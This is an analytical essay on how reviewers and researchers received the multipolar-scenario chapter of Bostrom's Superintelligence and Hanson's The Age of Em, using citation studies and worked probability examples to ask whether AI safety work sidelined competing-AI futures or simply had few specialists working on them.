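# How readers received the multipolar chapter of Superintelligence and The Age of Em, and whether that shows sidelining or outnumbering

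## The two books and the charge of neglect

Two books from the mid-2010s describe what could happen once machines can do whatever human minds can do. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote mainly about a future in which one AI comes to dominate the world, and about how its makers might keep it on their side. He also gave a chapter to a future with many competing AIs. The economist Robin Hanson devoted *The Age of Em* (2016) to one version of that second future. Critics have since complained that people working on AI safety, the effort to prevent disasters from advanced AI, thought a great deal about a single dominant AI and very little about many competing ones. The reception of these books is a fair test of that complaint because both were early, well-known sources on a future with many AIs.

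A few terms recur in the dispute. A superintelligence is a mind that far outperforms humans in practically every field. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which might last days or decades. A singleton is a single decision-maker at the highest level of the world that can prevent any challenge to its control. An AI or a world government could be one. In a multipolar scenario, several advanced AIs, or groups that hold them, compete and none controls the world. The control problem is how to ensure that a superintelligent AI does what its makers want. An em is a whole brain emulation, a software copy of a particular human brain that thinks and works as the person would.

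Much of the disagreement over one AI or many comes down to the speed of takeoff. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), gives the condition in a form that is easy to work with: for the leading project to pull away, the time in which its AI doubles its own capability must be much shorter than its lead over the nearest rival. Suppose the rival is six months behind. If capability doubles every week, the leader fits in 26 doublings before the rival reaches the same starting line, a gain of some 67 million times. If capability doubles every six months, the leader fits in one, and the rival then starts doubling too. The first case favours a singleton and the second a multipolar scenario. (The numbers are only an illustration. Millidge himself leans weakly against a very fast takeoff, partly because training a successor model now takes three to six months.)

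### Chapter 11 of Superintelligence

Bostrom discusses many AIs in chapter 11, "Multipolar scenarios", which sits between two pairs of chapters on control. Chapter 9 covers ways to limit what an AI can do or to shape its goals, and chapter 10 compares kinds of AI, such as question-answering oracles. Chapters 12 and 13 cover how to give an AI values and which values to give it. The figures below are based on the first edition's table of contents. They count each chapter as running up to the first page of the next, and the main text as 260 pages.

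| Chapter | Pages | Share of main text |
|---|---|---|
| 9. The control problem | 18 | 7% |
| 10. Oracles, genies, sovereigns, tools | 14 | 5% |
| 11. Multipolar scenarios | 26 | 10% |
| 12. Acquiring values | 24 | 9% |
| 13. Choosing the criteria for choosing | 19 | 7% |
| Chapters 9, 10, 12 and 13 together | 75 | 29% |

Chapter 11 is the third longest of the book's fifteen chapters and longer than any single control chapter. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, nonetheless remarked on how little space Bostrom gave to multipolar outcomes. Her remark is fair if chapter 11 is compared with the four control chapters together, which have nearly three times as many pages. As a rough baseline, unbiased readers who spread their attention evenly over the pages would have discussed control about three times as often as chapter 11. This baseline slightly understates the book's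 coverage of multipolar dangers, since about nine pages of chapter 14 deal with collaboration and the race between rival projects.

The chapter has three parts. In the first, "Of horses and men", Bostrom asks what happens to ordinary people when machines can do all the work. He assumes that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, governments regulate little and property rights hold. So far, machines have mostly complemented human labour and so raised wages, much as carriages and ploughs once made horses more useful. Motor vehicles then replaced the horses. If machines likewise become full substitutes for people, a human worker can charge no more than the machine costs, which may be less than a human needs to live on.

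All income then goes to the owners of capital. That income would be large, so people with investments could become very rich, while people without any would depend on charity or redistribution. Bostrom adds an argument from Thomas Malthus, the economist who held in 1798 that population tends to outgrow output until wages sink to subsistence. If every new person or program receives a share from a common pool, the kinds that reproduce most will spread until resources run short. Programs copy themselves far faster than people have children, so this could happen soon after the transition. Bostrom thinks it could be avoided by making parents provide for their offspring from their own resources.

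The second part, "Life in an algorithmic economy", covers the machine minds. Grace (2015) summarizes it page by page in *Superintelligence 18*, one of the weekly posts for her reading group. Biological humans might lead poor and meagre lives, but there could be so many AIs that their welfare counts for more, if they matter morally. The AIs might live much like slaves, and competition might select the ones that like it. Because emulations are cheap to copy, employers will often find it convenient to make a copy for one job and then switch it off, which in a sense kills a person. Bostrom leaves open whether such workers would be happy.

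Bostrom also worries about what will survive in the long run. If minds without conscious experience can do paid work more efficiently, competition may favour them. Minds may also outsource more and more of their thinking until little of the individual is left. The result could be an advanced civilization with nobody there to benefit. Bostrom argues that nothing in evolution rules this out, because even good things that evolved in the past may not survive selection under new conditions. This part of the chapter bears most directly on safety, because the outcome could arise without anyone building a rogue AI, and solving the control problem for each separate AI would not obviously prevent it.

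In the third part, Bostrom asks whether a singleton might still form after the transition. One possibility he considers is a second transition, for instance from ems to fully artificial superintelligence, which could give one party the decisive lead that nobody gained in the first. Another is the rise of "superorganisms", large groups of copies that all care only about the group. A firm made of such copies would have much less trouble getting employees to work toward the same goal, and could grow beyond the size at which human organizations become unwieldy. Lastly, he considers unification by treaty, which might be easier among minds that can commit to agreements more credibly than humans can, though the same technology might also help them hide violations.

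About nine of the chapter's 26 pages concern how a multipolar world might still end in a singleton. A commenter on the forum post *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* gave two justifications for the book's focus on singletons: multipolar scenarios may well turn into unipolar ones within decades or centuries, and singletons are easier to analyse. A reader who put the chapter aside for the first reason would be following an argument from the chapter itself. The second reason is weaker, because being easy to analyse makes a case a good place to start but is no evidence of how likely it is.

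### The Age of Em

Hanson starts from the guesses that the next change on the scale of farming or industry will come from machines able to replace human workers wholesale, and that the first such machines will be ems, within roughly a century. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a magazine review of the book, lists the three technologies Hanson thinks are necessary: fast, cheap computers; fast, cheap brain scanners; and detailed, working models of brain cells. With these, people could copy a brain accurately and run the copy without understanding how intelligence works.

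Hanson takes the arrival of ems as given and applies the textbook results of existing disciplines to it, first physics and electrical engineering, then economics and business, and finally sociology and psychology. Other writers on the subject argue about whether ems would be conscious, or describe utopias and dystopias. Hanson tries to avoid creative or contrarian theories. He wants a simple baseline that others can vary, and he calls many of his conclusions weak guesses.

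The central prediction is that competition should fill most jobs with copies of a few hundred to a thousand extremely productive people, because once an excellent worker exists as software, anyone with the rights to the file can run a million copies. All the copies of one person form a "clan". Many are short-lived "spurs", which an em splits off to do a few hours' work before they end or retire to a very slow speed. Because the supply of workers is practically unlimited, wages fall. In Klein (2016), *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, an interview for an MIT research group, Hanson says they would barely cover the cost for an em to exist. Bostrom describes the same Malthusian mechanism in the first part of chapter 11.

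Growth, on the other hand, would be enormous. Hanson bases this partly on history. By his figures, the population of foragers doubled about every 250,000 years and that of farmers every 1,000 years, while industrial output doubles about every 15 years. Each step shortened the doubling time by a factor of roughly 67 to 250. Another step of that size would bring it down to between about three and twelve weeks, and his baseline for the em economy is a doubling every month or so. He admits that three data points are thin evidence for a trend, and he uses them only to suggest how large a change is possible. Since a typical em would run at about a thousand times human speed, an era of one or two calendar years could feel like millennia to the ems living in it. Hanson does not claim to know what would follow that era.

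Humans have a minor part in the book, which is mostly about the ems. They can no longer earn wages, so they live on their investments, away from the em cities, and as a group they get richer fast. Hanson concedes that people without assets need some protection, and he told Klein that everyone should hold assets or insurance against this future. The scenario is multipolar throughout, with clans, firms and cities competing, and Hanson thinks that for a long while we will be unable to coordinate worldwide to suspend such competition.

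Hanson does not regard the em world as a catastrophe. He told Klein that he was describing a likely scenario, not advocating it. *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, a critical post by the economist Bryan Caplan, quotes a passage from the book in which Hanson admits to breaking a taboo by assuming that society will mostly fail to prevent "outcomes that many find lamentable". In his chapter *Choices*, Hanson says that how one judges the em era depends on the criteria one uses, and he cites a survey in which people who judged possible futures for 2050 cared mostly about how warm and moral the people in them would be.

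Hanson gave his own valuation when Caplan pressed him on the Econlib blog (2016). On a scale from 0 for the worst future to 10 for the best, he gave 2 to a future in which humans never build AI and eventually die out naturally. He gave 5 to reaching the em stage with a decent chance of continuing beyond it, and said he would lower that to 4.9 if biological humans went extinct a year later. Caplan was appalled. Hanson replied in the comments that a tenth of a point is a huge harm if the total value of the future is huge. He still rated the em world well above a future without AI, so a safety researcher reading the book for a disaster to prevent would have had to decide without Hanson's help that the em world was one.

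### The charge and the obvious reply

The neglect charge is that the picture of a lone superintelligent maximizer, an AI that pursues one goal with all available means, led safety work to neglect multipolar dangers. Millidge made a recent version of this charge in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (7 January 2026), arguing that the classic literature almost always assumes that one AI ends up in complete control, so that aligning this one system (giving it the right goals) is all that matters.

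The charge contains two claims, one about quantity and one about cause, and the evidence for them is quite different. On quantity, Lewis Hammond and colleagues write in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that the vast majority of AI safety research has dealt with a single AI system, often with a single human. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, gave the fullest account of the cause in *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot*, a forum post from June 2021 or earlier. He recalls that influential people in the rationality community, the online circle where much early thinking about AI safety took place, deliberately avoided the subject of competing parties for a time because they feared provoking companies and states into a fight over whose values AI would serve. Researchers also began with one AI and one human because that is the simplest case. Their supporters may then have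 defended this starting point too stubbornly while outsiders were dismissing the whole subject, though Critch labels this last step speculation.

Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, disputed the diagnosis in the comments. He argued that the community thinks far more than ordinary AI researchers do about bargaining and competition between AIs, but avoids the separate activity of taking sides over who should hold power. Critch accepted the comparison with ordinary researchers, but he was measuring the community against the people most skilled at shifting the balance of power.

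A simpler reply is that the two classic books already covered the subject. Bostrom's 26 pages deal with wages, population, digital slavery and the loss of consciousness to competition, and Hanson's book describes one such world in detail, including its cooling pipes. Millidge himself calls Hanson perhaps one of the earliest thinkers about a world of many AIs. *Multipolar Scenarios*, an entry by Raemon and Dakara on the forum LessWrong, defines the term in one sentence and credits *Superintelligence* in the next.

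The existence of the two books refutes the claim that nobody had thought of multipolar dangers, but not the claim that safety work neglected them, because a text can exist and still go unused. The LessWrong entry is a small example, since it names Bostrom's book but uses none of the chapter's arguments. People can cite *Superintelligence* for the general idea that AI is dangerous without having read chapter 11, and they can treat *The Age of Em* as economics or futurism and never connect it with safety. They can also read both carefully and reject them for good reasons, or agree with them and then work on something else. Distinguishing between these cases requires looking at what reviewers, researchers and the safety community did with the pages on many AIs, compared with the pages on controlling one.

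## How to tell sidelining from outnumbering

Sidelining and outnumbering both result in few people writing about chapter 11 and *The Age of Em*, so we can't tell them apart by counting publications. Suppose 200 people in AI safety have read *Superintelligence*, and eight of them have since published something about competing AIs. (The numbers in this and the other worked examples are invented.) This would be outnumbering if only ten of the 200 knew enough economics or political science to work on the subject and eight of those ten did, while the other 190 found the chapter reasonable and went back to machine learning. It would be sidelining if 100 of the 200 could have worked on the subject, but 92 of them never considered it because they took the problem to be how to control one AI.

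The difference should show in how non-specialists treat the multipolar material when it comes up. If the material is outnumbered, they treat it as well as anything else outside their own work, summarizing it correctly, answering it and citing it where it is relevant. It gets little attention because few people specialize in it, and doubling the number of specialists would roughly double that attention. If the material is sidelined, picturing a single AI makes readers less likely to take it up than people with the same skills and interests who don't share that picture. Recruiting more people who share it would then change little.

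Argued rejection can look like sidelining because in both cases a reader sets the material aside over a belief about how AI will develop, such as that competition would soon end in a singleton. It is argued rejection when the reader states that reason and would reconsider if it proved wrong. For example, a reader who rejected multipolar scenarios because they expected a fast takeoff should go back to chapter 11 if they come to expect a slow one. Someone who had simply always heard the problem posed in terms of one AI would probably still ignore the chapter after the same change of view.

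Readers who doubt that ems will arrive before other kinds of human-level AI can also put down The Age of Em without forming a view on competition. They would be equally uninterested in a book about a single em that took over the world. One can check this explanation by looking at how the same readers respond to multipolar material that doesn't depend on ems. Chapter 11 of Superintelligence allows a partial check, because its second part relies heavily on emulations but its arguments about wages and population apply to any software that can work and copy itself.

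### The signs

| Sign | Sidelining | Outnumbering | Argued rejection | Rejected premise (*The Age of Em*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries cover the adjacent chapters and omit this material | Likely | Likely in short summaries, unlikely in full ones | Possible, but a careful writer would give the reason | Does not apply within one book; lists of AI scenarios may omit ems |
| Readers dismiss the material without argument | Likely | Unlikely | Impossible by definition | Possible, but aimed at ems |
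| Readers restate it as a problem about one AI | Likely | Unlikely | Only with an argument that many AIs would become one | No reason to expect it |
| Readers show interest, but no research follows | Likely | Likely if few readers have the skills | Unlikely, since the argument should also reduce interest | Possible, if readers enjoy the book as speculation |
| Later authors reinvent the idea without citing it | Likely | Possible | Unlikely | Likely, with other AIs in place of ems |
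| Attention is in proportion to the number of authors on the subject | Unlikely | Likely | Possible among the few who disagree with the argument | Possible for work that does not involve ems |

Omission is the easiest sign to observe and also the easiest to overrate. Suppose five reviewers each discuss six of the fifteen chapters of *Superintelligence*, chosen at random. Each reviewer misses a given chapter with probability 9/15, or 0.6, so all five miss it with probability 0.6^5, or about 8%. Across all fifteen chapters, that means the reviewers will on average leave slightly more than one chapter undiscussed (15 × 0.08 = 1.2). The 8% is therefore meaningful only for a chapter picked before checking which ones the reviewers missed. The neglect charge helps here because it picks out chapter 11 on other grounds.

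Random choice is a poor baseline in any case, because reviewers favour a book's opening, main thesis and most vivid stories, and write for readers with particular interests. If a reviewer has a one-in-five chance of discussing a late chapter on economics, instead of two in five, the probability that five reviewers all omit it is 0.8^5, or about 33%. Reviewers also read one another and the publisher's blurb. If all five worked from the same blurb, their reviews amount to a single observation, and the probability that they all omit the chapter is 60% under the original two-in-five assumption.

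Omitting chapter 11 means more in a long summary than in a short one. The omission seems more telling when a reviewer covers the control chapters on either side (9, 10, 12 and 13), but in a short review it is still close to what chance would produce. If a reviewer discusses those four chapters and two others picked at random from the remaining eleven, chapter 11 is missing 9 times out of 11, or 82% of the time. In a summary of twelve chapters, the figure falls to 3 in 11, or 27%, and a summary that claims to go through every chapter should never omit it. Outnumbering cannot easily explain a gap in a full summary, because a sentence on chapter 11 takes little effort and no training in economics.

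Omission and dismissal may also have different causes. In *Echo chambers and epistemic bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2018) distinguishes two ways a community can lose touch with other views. Members of an epistemic bubble do not hear certain voices, while members of an echo chamber may well hear them but have learned from their community to distrust the speakers. *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025), which builds on Nguyen's account, explains that a bubble can form unintentionally, through poor connections to the relevant sources. Nguyen's distinction is conceptual, and real communities can have features of both.

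The distinction is useful in practice because, according to Nguyen, showing people the missing evidence can shatter a bubble but may reinforce an echo chamber. If people neglected multipolar dangers because they hadn't seen the material, they should take an interest once they see it. If they had learned to discount it, they should push back, perhaps harder than before. A reading group that assigns chapter 11 to everyone comes close to testing this, although people who join a reading group on *Superintelligence* are hardly a random sample.

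Nguyen's categories describe how people treat sources, so they are less useful for single chapters. Anyone who owns *Superintelligence* has chapter 11, and presumably trusts Bostrom on it about as much as on chapter 9. An echo chamber therefore explains neglect of that chapter poorly, and a bubble explains it well only for people who know the book through summaries and conversation. Readers are more likely to distrust Hanson, because he is an economist with a separate book and often draws conclusions that others find repugnant. If readers dismissed either work without argument, they probably did so more with *The Age of Em*.

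It can be hard to say what counts as an argument. "Multipolar scenarios are unlikely because the leading AI would improve faster than its rivals could catch up" is a short argument, but a reviewer with 800 words may cut everything after "unlikely", which leaves a bare dismissal. Dismissals in places with no word limit, such as forum posts and their comments, are better evidence because the writer had room for a reason and other people could ask for one.

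Restatement is probably the most specific of the six signs. Bostrom worries that competition among many AIs could favour minds without conscious experience. A reader might report this as the danger that a powerful AI would not be conscious, and propose giving that AI the right values. That reader has engaged with the chapter but missed its main point, which is that no single designer would be able to choose. A shared picture of one AI would explain this mistake, but a shortage of economists would not. Some misreporting is normal, though. *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) reports that 9.5% of a sample of psychology citations plainly misrepresented their source. A few such errors about chapter 11 would therefore be unremarkable, unless nearly all of them turned many AIs into one.

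Most interest in any subject leads to no research, so a lack of research by readers interested in the multipolar chapter means little without a comparison to other chapters. Suppose 40 readers name chapter 11 as the part they most want to pursue and two of them do, while 60 name the control problem and 30 of them do. The rates are 5% and 50%. Outnumbering in its simplest form cannot explain this gap, since the two groups of interested readers are similar in size. Sidelining could explain it, but the gap could also arise because funders pay for control research, or because nobody knows how to do experiments on an economy that does not exist yet. Showing sidelining would require further evidence, for instance that people with a workable project on multipolar dangers were told it was not really AI safety.

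A later author who presents an idea as new, and explains it from scratch without mentioning Bostrom or Hanson, probably did not know that they had discussed it, as one would expect if the people around that author regarded the material as irrelevant. But a citation can also be missing because the idea succeeded. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed out that some ideas become so familiar that people stop crediting anyone for them, a limit of citation data noted in Petrovich's *Accumulation of Knowledge in Para-Scientific Areas. The Case of Analytic Philosophy* (2018). *Creative Destruction*, by McMahan and McFarland, analysed millions of journal articles and found that papers generally suffer a dramatic loss of future citations once a formal review article has cited them. A later author who uses the idea without explaining it, or who credits a survey that credits Bostrom, is therefore evidence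 that the idea spread.

Proportional attention is the one sign on the list that favours outnumbering. If a tenth of the authors in the field work on multipolar dangers, they should produce about a tenth of its papers, and the rest should cite those papers about as often as they cite other work outside their own specialty. This test is weak if it counts as specialists only people who have already published on the subject, because that makes attention proportional almost by definition. It needs an independent count, for example of people who list the subject among their research interests.

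### How people normally cite a book with many ideas

If only a few of the papers that cite *Superintelligence* use chapter 11, that may not be unusual. Researchers who study citations have found that most of the other famous books they examined are known for one or two ideas.

Henry Small proposed an explanation in *Cited Documents as Concept Symbols* (1978). He found that authors who cited the same highly cited chemistry document very consistently associated it with the same concept. The document had become a standard symbol for one method, result or idea. *Citation concept analysis (CCA)* (Bornmann, Wray and Haunschild, 2019) bases its method on Small's proposal. If *Superintelligence* has become the symbol for the idea that advanced AI could be dangerous, many of its citations will be generic, made only for that idea.

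Many citations contribute little even to the paper that contains them. In *Some Results on the Function and Quality of Citations* (1975), Michael Moravcsik and Poovanalingam Murugesan classified the citations in 30 articles on theoretical high-energy physics along five dimensions. One dimension separated organic citations, which the article needs, from perfunctory ones, which merely acknowledge other work. According to Petrovich, they classed 41% as perfunctory and concluded that this cast serious doubt on citations as an indication of quality. In a follow-up, *Variation of the nature of citation measures with journals and scientific specialties* (1978), they tested whether the classification, which depends on judgement, could be reproduced, and reported that the tests strengthened it.

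Perfunctory citations of books are often general mentions. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), a review of the research on citations, says that McCain and Salvucci went through 574 passages in which 497 papers cited *The Mythical Man-Month*, Frederick Brooks's book on managing software projects. They needed a category called "generalia" for passages that described the book only in general terms.

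Bornmann and his co-authors automated this kind of reading. They listed the main concepts in a book, chose search terms for each concept, and counted how often the terms occurred in the text around each citation of the book. They did this for *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* by Thomas Kuhn, who argued that sciences alternate between normal work under a shared framework, or paradigm, and revolutions that replace it. They also did it for two books by Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable by evidence.

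In the 2019 preprint, 82% of the passages that named any of Kuhn's concepts named "paradigm", 13% "scientific revolution", 9% "normal science", 4% "anomaly", 3.5% "incommensurability" and 2% "crisis" (a passage can name more than one). For Popper, 92% named "falsification" and 6% "induction". The abstract of the published version, which Aarhus University reproduces, puts "paradigm" at only about 40%. It doesn't explain the change, but the published figure may be a share of all citing papers with text. In the preprint, only 52% of the papers with usable text about Kuhn contained any of the search terms, and 82% of 52% is about 43%. On either figure, "paradigm" is well ahead of Kuhn's other concepts.

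The reception of the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's concepts is somewhat more even. *Citation Concept Analysis (CCA) of concepts introduced by Pierre Bourdieu* (Bornmann, Crothers and Haunschild, 2025) found that about 34% of the citing passages concern social capital, and about 24% each concern cultural capital and habitus, his term for ingrained dispositions. About 1% each concern doxa and reflexivity.

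Most of a famous book's ideas get a few percent of its citations even when nobody has anything against them. Kuhn's idea of crisis gets about 2%, although it is an essential step in his account of how one paradigm replaces another, and it would be odd to say that a hostile framing had suppressed it. Imagine 100 papers that cite *Superintelligence*, of which 41 do so perfunctorily, as in the physics sample, and suppose that none of the other 59 uses chapter 11. If each had used it with a probability equal to its 10% share of the book's pages, the chance of finding none would be 0.9^59, or about 0.2%. If chapter 11 fared like "anomaly" in Kuhn, at 4%, the chance would be 9%, and if it fared like "crisis", it would be 30%. How surprising it would be to find no uses therefore depends on whether the baseline comes from page counts or from other books. Other books seem the better guide, though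 Kuhn and Popper are much older and more famous, and an idea that runs through a whole book is not quite comparable to a chapter.

The method also has gaps. Usable text was available for only 12% of the papers citing Kuhn and 14% of those citing Popper. A word search misses authors who discuss an idea in other terms. This would be a serious problem for multipolar scenarios, which people also discuss as "competition", "race dynamics" or "many AIs". Of the papers with text about Kuhn, 48% contained none of the search terms, and for Popper the figure was 69%. Some of these papers cite Kuhn or Popper only generically, and others must concern ideas that were not on the list.

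Page numbers are more precise where authors supply them. Bornmann and colleagues report that Björn Hammarfelt (2011) traced citations to *Illuminations*, a collection of essays by the critic Walter Benjamin, down to the page. Most went to a few essays. The most cited page, with 327 citations, was the first page of "The Work of Art in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction". Page references can therefore show which part of a book people have in mind, but not how far into it they read.

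What readers cite also depends on their field. Bornmann and colleagues also report on a study of *How People Learn*, a report by the US National Academies that draws on both education research and cognitive science. Education papers mostly cited the parts based on education research, and cognitive science papers were more likely to cite the parts based on cognitive science. *Citations* (2016), a paper on what citations measure, compared references to Merton in two journals and found that on the sociological side he had become a background figure, cited incidentally. Chapter 11 draws largely on economics and evolutionary theory. If its readers were mostly computer scientists and philosophers, the tendency to cite material from one's own field would be enough to predict few citations, and the explanation would be closer to outnumbering than to sidelining.

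Citations are a poor place to look for arguments against an idea. Chubin and Moitra found in 1975 that negative citations were a small fraction of the total in physics, and Petrovich lists later studies that support the same conclusion for scientists in general. People who reject an idea mostly leave it out of their papers, so citations may not distinguish a reader who thought hard about chapter 11 and found it unconvincing from one who never read it.

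Citation data can sometimes show sidelining if we also know what the papers say. Steven Greenberg (2009) studied a belief about a protein and a muscle disease, using a network of 242 papers and 675 citations. He knew from the papers themselves which ones supported the belief and which undermined it, and he found a bias against citing those that undermined it. A comparable test for multipolar dangers would check whether papers whose conclusions depend on there being only one AI mention the work that questions this assumption. If a paper on how to train a single model to follow instructions didn't cite chapter 11, that wouldn't be evidence of sidelining, because the paper doesn't depend on anything in the chapter.

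### Combining the signs

Most of the signs could appear under any of the explanations, so a sign supports sidelining only to the extent that it is more likely under sidelining than under the others. If a sign has a 60% chance of appearing under sidelining and a 20% chance under outnumbering, observing it moves even odds to 3 to 1 in favour of sidelining, or from a 50% to a 75% probability. Looking for the sign and not finding it is also evidence. The chance of its not appearing is 40% under sidelining and 80% under outnumbering, so even odds become 2 to 1 in favour of outnumbering.

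Three such signs can be multiplied, 3 by 3 by 3, to give odds of 27 to 1 only if, under each hypothesis, seeing one sign leaves the probability of the others unchanged. The signs discussed here clearly fail that condition. A reviewer who omits chapter 11 leaves readers unaware of it, and they may then reinvent its ideas without citing it. Given the omission, the reinvention is likely under either hypothesis. If its probability is, say, 0.9 under sidelining and 0.75 under outnumbering, it adds a ratio of only 1.2, and the two signs together give odds of 3.6 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Five reviews that omit the chapter because they all followed the same blurb are, as before, about as much evidence as one.

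The calculation also has to include the other explanations. Suppose four explanations are equally likely at first, and the sign has probability 0.6 under sidelining, 0.5 under a rejected premise, 0.4 under argued rejection and 0.2 under outnumbering. After the sign appears, sidelining is three times as likely as outnumbering, but its probability has risen only from 25% to 35%. Comparing just those two would have put it at 75%. The calculation also treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, when more than one can be true. Some readers may have rejected chapter 11 for good reasons while others ignored it out of habit, in which case the useful question is how many there were of each.

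### When the framing causes the outnumbering

So far, this section has taken the number of people who work on multipolar dangers as given, but that number could be small because the field shares a picture of one AI. If the introductory reading, grants and job descriptions all present AI safety as the task of controlling one system, people who care about competition between AIs may go into economics or politics, or never learn that the field could use them. Those who remain might treat chapter 11 fairly whenever it comes up. Every test of how they treat it would then favour outnumbering, even though the charge of neglect would still be largely correct.

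An early imbalance can also persist after its cause has gone. Suppose ten of a field's 100 researchers study multipolar dangers, and each newcomer picks an existing researcher at random and takes up that person's subject. When the field has grown to 1,000, the expected share studying multipolar dangers is still 10%, although no newcomer was biased against the subject. The original share might have been small because of the deliberate avoidance that Critch remembers, because one AI and one human make the simplest case to start from, or just because of who happened to be around. The present share would be the same in each case, so only evidence about the early years can distinguish these causes.

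To tell the hypotheses apart, one can ask separately how people treated the material once they had encountered it and why so few specialized in it. Sidelining, in the narrow sense, is about how people treated the material. The broader charge of neglect also covers keeping people out of the subject.

Economists and political scientists offer a comparison for the question about numbers, because they had no attachment to the idea of a lone superintelligent maximizer and they ordinarily study competition. If they also wrote little about a world of many advanced AIs in the same years, something other than the framing was keeping people away. The total amount they wrote about such a world would be misleading, because in the 2010s most of them may not have taken advanced AI seriously in any form. The better measure is the share of their writing about AI at or above human level that assumed many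 AIs rather than one.

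## What reviewers of Superintelligence discussed and left out

Six substantial pieces from 2014 and 2015 explain how Bostrom thinks an AI might take over the world and what might stop it. None of them describes chapter 11, at least in the portions coded below. We would expect this gap if the neglect charge is right. But all six also omit at least one of the four control chapters, and reviewers who rejected the idea of a single dominant AI left out chapter 11 too.

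Hanson posted *I Still Don't Get Foom* on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in July 2014, the week he got the book. ("Foom" is slang for one AI's sudden leap from modest ability to overwhelming power.) Davis's *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014) set out a computer scientist's objections in five pages. Brundage's *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015) reviewed the book for the journal Futures, and Geist's *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?* (2015) reviewed it for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The AI developer Ben Goertzel published a 33-page response, *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015). Khatchadourian's *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), in The New Yorker, is a profile of Bostrom and only partly a review.

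The table counts a chapter as discussed if the writer takes up one of its arguments, even without naming it. The entries for Geist are based on about the first three-fifths of his review, and those for Khatchadourian on a little under the first third of his profile, so a "no" in those rows applies only to that part. The sample leaves out the reviews in The Economist and The Guardian and the one by the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence.

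| Piece | Chapters discussed | Describes chapter 11? | How many AIs or rival projects come up | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | 2–5 | No | As an objection to a takeover by one project | Yes, at length |
| Davis | All but 10 and 11 | No | Only in a quotation, as troubles a singleton would end | No |
| Brundage | 1–5, 7–10, 14, 15 | No | As an objection, and as a race between projects | Yes, quoting Hanson |
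| Geist (part) | 2, 4–9, 12 | No | As present-day military competition | Yes, briefly |
| Goertzel | 1, 4, 7, 8, 14 | No | As an unlikely contest, and as a safeguard | Briefly |
| Khatchadourian (part) | 4, 8, 15 | No | In one clause about space empires | No |

Davis comes closest to covering the whole book. He even quotes a passage in which Bostrom says that a singleton would end wars, technology races and "undesirable forms of competition and evolution". Those are the dangers of chapter 11, but Davis quotes the list only to show how much Bostrom expects of a superintelligence. To make an AI safe, Davis proposes picking a set of admirable dead people and telling the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He doesn't consider a difficulty raised by chapter 11, that if many firms run AIs, a firm that gives its AI this instruction may lose business to one that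 doesn't.

Geist makes a more revealing mistake when he praises Bostrom for dismissing machine consciousness as largely irrelevant to the hazards of intelligent machines. That is correct for the chapters about one AI, since a machine that turns the planet into paperclips is equally deadly whether or not it feels anything, but not for chapter 11, where one of the main hazards is that competition will favour minds without conscious experience. Geist does care about competition between states. He warns that submarine-hunting drones could upset the strategic balance between them, and complains that the book offers little help with such problems.

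Khatchadourian treats the choice between one AI and many as a curiosity. He lists it among the topics of conversation at Bostrom's institute, where people discussed whether a single intergalactic machine intelligence would be more ethical than an empire housing millions of digital minds. He then describes three possible futures as seen from Bostrom's office: a sublime posthuman condition, extinction, and something like the status quo. A crowded economy of poor digital workers fits none of them.

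### Brundage's review

Brundage is the most sympathetic of the reviewers and mostly follows the book's order. He covers the history of AI, the paths to superintelligence, the speed of takeoff, the argument that a superintelligence with badly chosen goals would be catastrophic, and approaches to safe design, such as oracles that only answer questions. He then says that Bostrom broadens his scope in the final chapters beyond individual superintelligent systems to society as a whole, but Bostrom had already done so in chapter 11. Someone who knew the book only from this review would think its social analysis consisted of principles for steering technology and advice on cooperation, and would not learn that it discusses wages, population or emulated workers.

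Brundage showed some interest in many AIs, since he gives a paragraph to Hanson's view that innovation is too widely distributed for one project to outgrow the rest of the world. He also cites two other doubts about an intelligence explosion, the rapid self-improvement that Bostrom thinks could follow human-level AI. Grace had found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology speeds up its progress, which weakens the case that an AI working on its own improvement would improve rapidly. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that growing complexity might limit AI to roughly human intelligence with quick access to more knowledge.

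If Bengio is right, superintelligence may never arrive, and if Grace is right, it may arrive slowly. If Hanson is right, it may still arrive and transform the world, but in many places at once, and a reader would want to know what such a world is like. Brundage treats all three doubts as reasons for uncertainty about the book's main scenario. He then considers what the book is worth if no dominant superintelligence arises. He names its lessons on designing less powerful AI systems to be ethical and its example of how to analyse the risks of future technology, but doesn't mention the multipolar chapter, which Bostrom wrote for that case.

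Ignorance probably doesn't explain why Brundage says nothing specific about chapter 11. He cites one of Grace's posts for her reading group and thanks her for comments on a draft, and he was still revising in July 2015, months after the group had reached that chapter. Lack of space is a more plausible reason, since the printed review takes up four pages including references and he also says nothing specific about chapters 6, 12 and 13. He does discuss competition, calling collaboration between AI projects critically important and faulting Bostrom for not explaining how companies in a competitive market could be induced to invest in one another. But these remarks concern the race to build superintelligence, while chapter 11 is mostly about what happens afterwards.

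### Goertzel's review

Goertzel says at the start of his article that he will discuss only the points that bear directly on existential risk, because they have attracted the most attention in the media and among intellectuals. Lack of space can't explain the omission, since the article includes Yudkowsky's admission that he can't recall what his liver does. (Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, and many of the book's ideas go back to him.)

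This restriction is tighter than it sounds because Goertzel takes existential risk to mean the total annihilation of the human race. Bostrom's definition also includes the permanent loss of most of what intelligent life could have achieved. A civilization of machines with no conscious experience is an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, but not necessarily on Goertzel's if some humans survive. Much of chapter 11 therefore falls outside Goertzel's subject. The control chapters should fall inside it, but he doesn't describe their proposals either. He concentrates on whether a superintelligence would be hostile and who should be allowed to build one.

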